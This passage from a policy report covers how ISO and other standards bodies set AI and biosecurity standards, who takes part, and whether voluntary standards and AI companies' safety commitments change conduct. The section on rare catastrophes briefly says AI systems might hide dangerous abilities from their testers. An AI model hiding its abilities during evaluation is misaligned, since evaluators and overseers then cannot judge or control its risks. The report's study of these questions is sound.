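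### How far state backing got WAPI

WAPI, the Chinese encryption method for wireless networks, had very strong state support. In 2003 the government announced that all wireless equipment sold in China would have to use it. The encryption algorithm was secret, and foreign manufacturers could get access only by working with approved Chinese companies, some of which were their competitors. After protests from chipmakers and the US government, China postponed the requirement indefinitely in April 2004. It then submitted WAPI to ISO, but lost the 2006 vote to the US-based IEEE's method. A second attempt, begun in 2009, also failed.

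China could get its proposal to a vote, but it had one vote like everyone else, and the proposal was defeated. Even so, from 2009 Chinese regulators approved phones with Wi-Fi only if they also supported WAPI, and Apple added WAPI to iPhones for the Chinese market in 2010.

Even with approval, WAPI might not have been used abroad. The ITU accepted China's own standard for third-generation mobile phones in 2000, but Clingendael notes that it was never widely adopted around the world.

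The WAPI case is reassuring about ISO's voting rules but less so about AI, because WAPI faced an established rival and a proposal on testing AI agents might have none. China also has far more experience now, with about three times as many ISO leadership posts in 2023 as in 2012. A well-written Chinese draft that arrived first might succeed on its merits, and other countries would then have to decide whether they objected to the text or only to its origin.

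### What the United States wants

The Trump administration supports technical standards for AI but opposes most new international rules. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 criticised international bodies for promoting burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, and told officials to use the American position in those bodies to support innovation and counter Chinese influence. A month earlier, the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to represent American interests abroad, including by opposing foreign regulation that the department considers unnecessary. In line with this policy, the government also refused to sign the Paris Call and opposed new AI bodies at the G20.

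The United States is well placed to pursue this policy at ISO. ANSI runs the secretariat of SC 42 and that of JTC 1, which has 35 participating countries and 65 observers, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC Joint Technical Committee (JTC) 1, Information Technology*. ANSI is a private association, so American experts can keep working at ISO even when their government leaves an organisation such as the WHO. But Barrett found that the number of American leadership posts across ISO has fallen since about 2015.

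NIST is also writing "zero drafts" on AI subjects, including testing. It collects comments from anyone who wants to contribute, writes a preliminary text and offers it to a standards body. This could let the United States write the first draft on several subjects. It also gives people who could never join a committee a chance to comment before the main choices are made.

Under the policy, the United States could support a standard on testing frontier models, such as the one the US committee INCITS has begun. The administration would probably resist an international standard that set a limit on risk, particularly if foreign laws made it compulsory.

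### Should a private committee decide how much risk is acceptable?

A committee that sets a minimum length for DNA screening makes a technical decision that also affects public safety. A lower minimum produces more false alarms, and the companies that would have to review them are well represented on the committee. Some countries have never sent a delegate, even though their people could die in an epidemic.

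In the foreword to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2025*, the bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, writes that developing countries sit on less than a third of ISO's technical committees on average, and describes their absence as "acquiescing to the priorities of advanced economies". Bjørkholt argues that private bodies such as ISO increasingly need democratic legitimacy as they move from technical subjects to social ones. Expertise can justify a decision about the size of a bank card, because few people lose by it, but it is a weaker justification for deciding how much danger other people should accept.

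ISO's defenders have three main answers:

- **National delegations.** Any country has "full and equal opportunity" to take part through its national standards body, according to ISO's *International Standards at the heart of development* (2025).
- **Public comment.** Many national bodies invite comments from the public on drafts before they vote.
- **Voluntary use.** Nobody has to follow an ISO standard, and a legislature that dislikes one can write its own rule.

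Countries formally have an equal opportunity, but the survey shows that few poor countries can use it. Public comment usually comes at the enquiry stage, when the scope is fixed and much of the text is hard to change. The best of the three answers is that standards are voluntary, so an elected government can refuse to adopt one. This is less convincing when a law presumes that companies following a standard comply with that law, or when trade rules require governments to base regulation on the standard. A small country may also lack the experts to write an alternative.

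Keeping politics out of standards committees may help them reach agreement. In the University of Oslo's *How international standards are transforming the world*, Bjørkholt says that experts can agree on technical details while diplomats are deadlocked, partly because few people are watching. Standards bodies could lose this advantage if they took on more politically sensitive subjects, which is one more reason for governments to set the limits on risk themselves.

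### ISO and the International Labour Organization

The International Labour Organization (ILO) is a UN agency in which governments, employers and workers all have votes. When ISO decided to write a standard on social responsibility, which would cover how organisations treat their workers, the ILO objected that ISO was encroaching on its mandate. Unions that had a vote at the ILO would have none at ISO.

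In 2005 ISO and the ILO agreed that ISO's text would be consistent with the ILO's labour standards. ISO also changed its usual way of working by asking countries to choose experts from six groups: industry, government, labour, consumers, non-governmental organisations, and a sixth that included researchers. Sweden and Brazil led the work together, and about 450 experts from 99 countries took part.

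ISO published the result, ISO 26000, in 2010, after an unusually representative process that took about five years. The standard contains guidance but no requirements, so nobody can be certified against it. It is unclear from this case alone whether wider participation caused the weaker text, since many companies and governments did not want a certifiable standard anyway.

In 2013 ISO and the ILO agreed to cooperate on a workplace safety standard, but the arrangement ended after they disagreed over how closely ISO had to follow the ILO's texts. ISO published the standard, ISO 45001, without the ILO's support in 2018. The World Bank lists it among ISO's five best-selling standards, so the lack of support does not seem to have deterred many buyers. A UN agency can therefore influence an ISO text by bargaining early, but it cannot stop one. The WHO would have less influence over a standard on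 dual-use research than the ILO had over ISO 45001, because it is not even a liaison organisation of the biotechnology committee.

### Do the remedies work?

ISO pays for delegates from eligible developing countries to attend meetings on their national priorities. Other schemes offer training and fellowships, or pair a national body in a rich country with one in a poorer country, as CEN-CENELEC's *The World Bank dedicates flagship publication to standards* (2026) describes. ISO spent only 2.7 million francs on such capacity building in 2024, about 5 per cent of its revenue.

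Online meetings have removed much of the travel cost. ISO held 89 per cent of its 7,879 technical meetings in 2023 online or in hybrid form. Online meetings did not close the large gap in delegates, which the survey found a year later, but there are no comparable figures from before the change to show whether the gap had narrowed. The share of ISO's leadership posts held by countries outside the OECD, other than China, has stayed at about 4.5 per cent for the past decade.

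Wider participation does not seem to slow the work much. The World Bank found that each additional country on a committee is associated with about three more days of development time, so 20 more countries would add roughly two months to a process that usually takes about three years. This is a correlation, and countries that joined to block a text could cause much longer delays. Standards also tend to sell better in countries that helped write them, although this may be because countries join the committees whose standards they already expect to use.

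Direct funding has the clearest results for civil society. The EU gives grants to a few organisations that represent workers, consumers, small businesses and the environment in standards work. Two of them, the European Trade Union Confederation and Small Business Standards, are liaison organisations of SC 42. The grants have helped get them into the committee, but little public evidence shows how often their comments change a text. Kerry proposes that foundations also pay for civil society groups to take part, and that new intermediary bodies follow the drafts for groups that cannot attend. A funder concerned about biosecurity could start with the biotechnology committee, which is about to decide what the next DNA screening standard will require.

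## Do voluntary standards change what organisations do?

Voluntary standards sometimes change conduct, but the evidence is mixed. In two American studies, factories certified to the environmental management standard ISO 14001 broke air-pollution rules less often and cut emissions more than similar uncertified factories. But when the US chemical industry made outside audits compulsory for members of its own safety programme, the audits had no measurable effect on emissions or accidents. For AI, researchers have mostly scored companies on what they publish, so there is little evidence on whether voluntary commitments make models safer.

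### Certificates, procedures and harm

A factory can hold a certificate and have a written plan for maintaining its filters, and still pollute as much as before. Adopting a standard, changing procedures on paper and reducing harm are separate outcomes, and a count of certificates measures only adoption.

Even a study of harm can mislead because of *selection bias*. If well-run factories certify first, a simple comparison with uncertified factories overstates the standard's effect by including what good managers would have done anyway. Researchers try to correct for this by adjusting for each factory's past record, matching certified factories with similar uncertified ones, or following both groups over time.

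### ISO 14001 and ISO 9001

Potoski and Prakash's *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* studied 3,709 US facilities, 151 of which had an ISO 14001 certificate by the end of 2001. It used government records to measure how much of 2000 and 2001 each facility spent out of compliance with air-pollution rules.

Facilities with middling compliance records were the most likely to certify. Those that had complied throughout 1995 and 1996 were among the least likely, as were those that had never complied.

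Potoski and Prakash used a two-step model. It first estimates each facility's chance of certifying from traits such as its size, past compliance, inspections and emissions. It then compares compliance between certified and uncertified facilities, correcting for unmeasured traits that could affect both certification and compliance. They estimated that certification cut the time facilities spent out of compliance by 7.7 percentage points, which they round to "about 25 days out of a year". The margin of error is wide, from about 4 to 52 days.

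Most of the estimated effect comes from the model's correction. Certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4 per cent of the time and the others 12.5 per cent, a difference of only four days a year. The model's figure is larger because it is based on an estimate that the certified facilities would have been out of compliance about 19 per cent of the time without certification. This estimate depends on statistical assumptions that nobody can fully test, so the direction of the result is more believable than its size.

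A companion study of pollution itself, Potoski and Prakash's *Covenants with weak swords* (2005), found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, again after adjusting for past records and for the decision to certify. Other research is less consistent. *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, by Nemati, Zheng and Hu, found that among American makers of transport equipment, certification reduced on-site toxic releases only at the 10 per cent of sites with the largest releases, and did not reduce off-site releases.

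Some of the disagreement between studies may come from paper compliance, where a firm holds the certificate but does not follow the standard. Aravind and Christmann found that, among facilities certified to ISO 14001, those that had implemented the standard well had better environmental performance than those that had not. A study that treats all certified facilities alike averages the good and poor implementers together.

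The clearest gains from ISO 9001, the quality management standard, went to the companies that adopted it. In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) matched adopters with similar non-adopters in a sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Adopters were far less likely to go out of business, and the survivors' sales, employment and payroll grew faster. Matching cannot rule out that better managers both sought the certificate and kept their companies in business. The result also doesn't show that a safety standard would protect people outside the company, who don't benefit from its higher sales.

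### A test of outside audits

The US chemical industry provides a better test of auditing. Its trade association created the Responsible Care programme in 1988, after the Bhopal disaster in India and a leak in West Virginia. Members had to take part, but they assessed themselves, and the association never expelled anyone for breaking the rules. Participation raised plants' toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 16 per cent relative to comparable plants between 1988 and 2001.

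From 2005, the association required independent audits modelled on ISO 14001 certification. Because every member had to be audited, the results could not be skewed by which firms chose an audit. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) compared the change in members' emissions with the change at other chemical plants. Emissions fell in both groups, and the audits had no statistically significant effect.

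*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) used records from 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no significant effect on how likely or severe accidents were.

Audits may still be useful despite these results. By 2002, government rules already covered 75 per cent of the programme's original activities, up from 13 per cent in 1988, so the auditors may have had little left to add. The auditors also checked management systems rather than emissions. But the results are a reason for caution about ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, because its auditors also check procedures.

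No published study appears to test whether ISO/IEC 42001 certification changes safety outcomes. The standard is three years old, and the main ISO 14001 studies appeared nine years after that standard did. Researchers studying ISO 14001 could also draw on data from thousands of factories and a public register of toxic releases. AI has few frontier developers and no comparable register of harm, so the same methods would not work well even after a longer wait.

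### Did AI companies keep their promises?

Sixteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions, answered from what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two people independently scored every company, agreed on 76 per cent of the answers, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

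The average score was 53 per cent. Companies did best on marking AI-generated images and audio, at 92 per cent, partly because those that made no such models passed automatically. They did much worse on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, at 34 per cent. They did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives two averages for this, 17 and 22.9 per cent, but only the lower one fits its scores for individual companies.

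A score of zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public proof of action, but the company may still have acted. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish information, and companies have good reason to keep details of their security from thieves. A high score is also weak evidence of influence, because the study does not show what companies would have done without the commitments. For example, all 16 companies reported what their models could do, but doing so also helps them market those models.

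The promise companies made in Seoul in May 2024 was easier to check because it required them to publish a safety framework. Sixteen companies signed and four joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve that published a framework. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the original sixteen had not fully kept the promise.

The safety organisation SaferAI then scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Each framework got between 0 and 100 per cent on each criterion, and vague wording such as "may consider" scored lower than a firm commitment. The median score was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have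 scored 54 per cent.

Eight companies appear in both studies.

| Company | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The columns use different scales. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any adequate public evidence, while Stelling and colleagues measured the text of a single document against an ideal that no company had promised to meet. Rankings also depend on what a scorer counts. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point above Google DeepMind, but another index, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5, because it also considered conduct outside the frameworks. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write the framework of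 G42, which came third with 24 per cent.

A company may not follow even a good framework. xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the usual report on them. Its draft framework had also set specific limits on dangerous abilities. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's limits on cyber-attacks, and the final framework, published that August, left the limits out.

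Companies can also stay in compliance with a voluntary commitment by rewriting it. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of seven companies' frameworks and tracked each commitment. Of the existing commitments that changed in substance, 75 per cent became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. Google DeepMind, for instance, dropped a numerical example from its threshold for AI that speeds up research, but announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. The companies' own accounts of the revisions did not identify 64 per cent of all substantive changes, or 30 per cent if a general mention of the subject counts.

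The 75 per cent figure makes the trend look worse than it was, because it leaves out 173 new commitments. If those count as improvements, the share of changes that weakened a framework drops to about 48 per cent. Zhu also used AI models to help classify the changes and check the results, with no second human coder. Companies announced improvements more readily than retreats in seven of the eight revisions where Zhu could test this.

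None of these studies measures whether models became safer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the effectiveness of safety frameworks uncertain and notes that nobody has a standard way to audit whether companies follow them.

### What makes compliance more likely?

The threat of law has the broadest evidence behind it. Facilities that received more government inspections were more likely to adopt ISO 14001, as were those in states with stricter rules on hazardous air pollutants. Potoski and Prakash do not claim that the standard would still have worked under weaker laws. Their later comparison across countries, *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law* (2014), found that the standard's effect on pollution depended on how strict a country's own rules were.

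California now fines large AI developers up to $1 million for a violation of their own published framework. This encourages companies to keep their commitments, but also to commit to less. A law that sets minimum contents for a framework would reduce the incentive to commit to less. Zhu proposes a smaller change, requiring companies to list every substantive revision and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment.

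Customers can make a certificate almost compulsory, as Ford did by requiring one from its suppliers. But if a buyer asks only for the certificate, a supplier may get certified without following the standard. Christmann and Taylor studied Chinese companies certified to ISO's quality standard and found that how closely they followed it depended partly on whether customers checked and what penalties the companies expected. A business that buys access to a chatbot can check how well it answers questions, but can rarely check how well the developer guards the model's weights.

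Public reporting works best when outsiders can compare the figures. American factories must report their releases of hundreds of toxic chemicals, and Doshi, Dowell and Toffel write that this requirement is often credited with significant environmental improvements. AI companies' reports on their own tests give the public much less to compare, because each company chooses which tests to run.

Outside audits probably help most when they measure results. Managers and regulators told Potoski and Prakash that audits discouraged firms from ignoring ISO 14001, but the chemical industry's experience suggests that checking a firm's procedures may not reduce harm. NIST's monthly test of DNA screening is closer to what is needed, because it measures how many dangerous sequences a supplier catches.

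### Rare catastrophes

Factories pollute every day, so researchers can see within a few years whether a standard has helped, but they cannot do this for an engineered pandemic. Suppose a standard halves the yearly chance of a catastrophe, from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The chance of 20 years without one is 82 per cent without the standard (0.99²⁰) and 90 per cent with it (0.995²⁰). Twenty years without a catastrophe would therefore be almost no evidence of whether the standard worked.

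Industries such as aviation improved their safety rules by learning from accidents. Stelling and colleagues point out that this method works poorly for irreversible or global harms, and that AI systems might also hide dangerous abilities from the people testing them. Evaluators can instead measure near misses and attempted thefts, which are more common, and the share of planted dangerous orders that a DNA supplier catches. Estimating the risk of catastrophe from these measures still requires judgement.

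ISO 14001 also had an advantage that AI standards lack, because air-pollution law already set requirements for factories. Potoski and Prakash suspect that the standard worked partly by helping managers notice requirements they had missed. AI developers face far fewer settled requirements, and better management cannot give them a reliable test for dangerous abilities if none exists.

Partial compliance also helps less against deliberate misuse than against pollution or accidents. Each factory that cuts its pollution makes the air cleaner, and each careful laboratory reduces the total risk of accidents. But screening by 19 out of 20 DNA suppliers may only delay someone who wants a dangerous sequence, because the twentieth may still sell it. Voluntary standards are likely to miss that supplier, just as the factories that never obeyed air-pollution law were among the least likely to adopt ISO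 14001.
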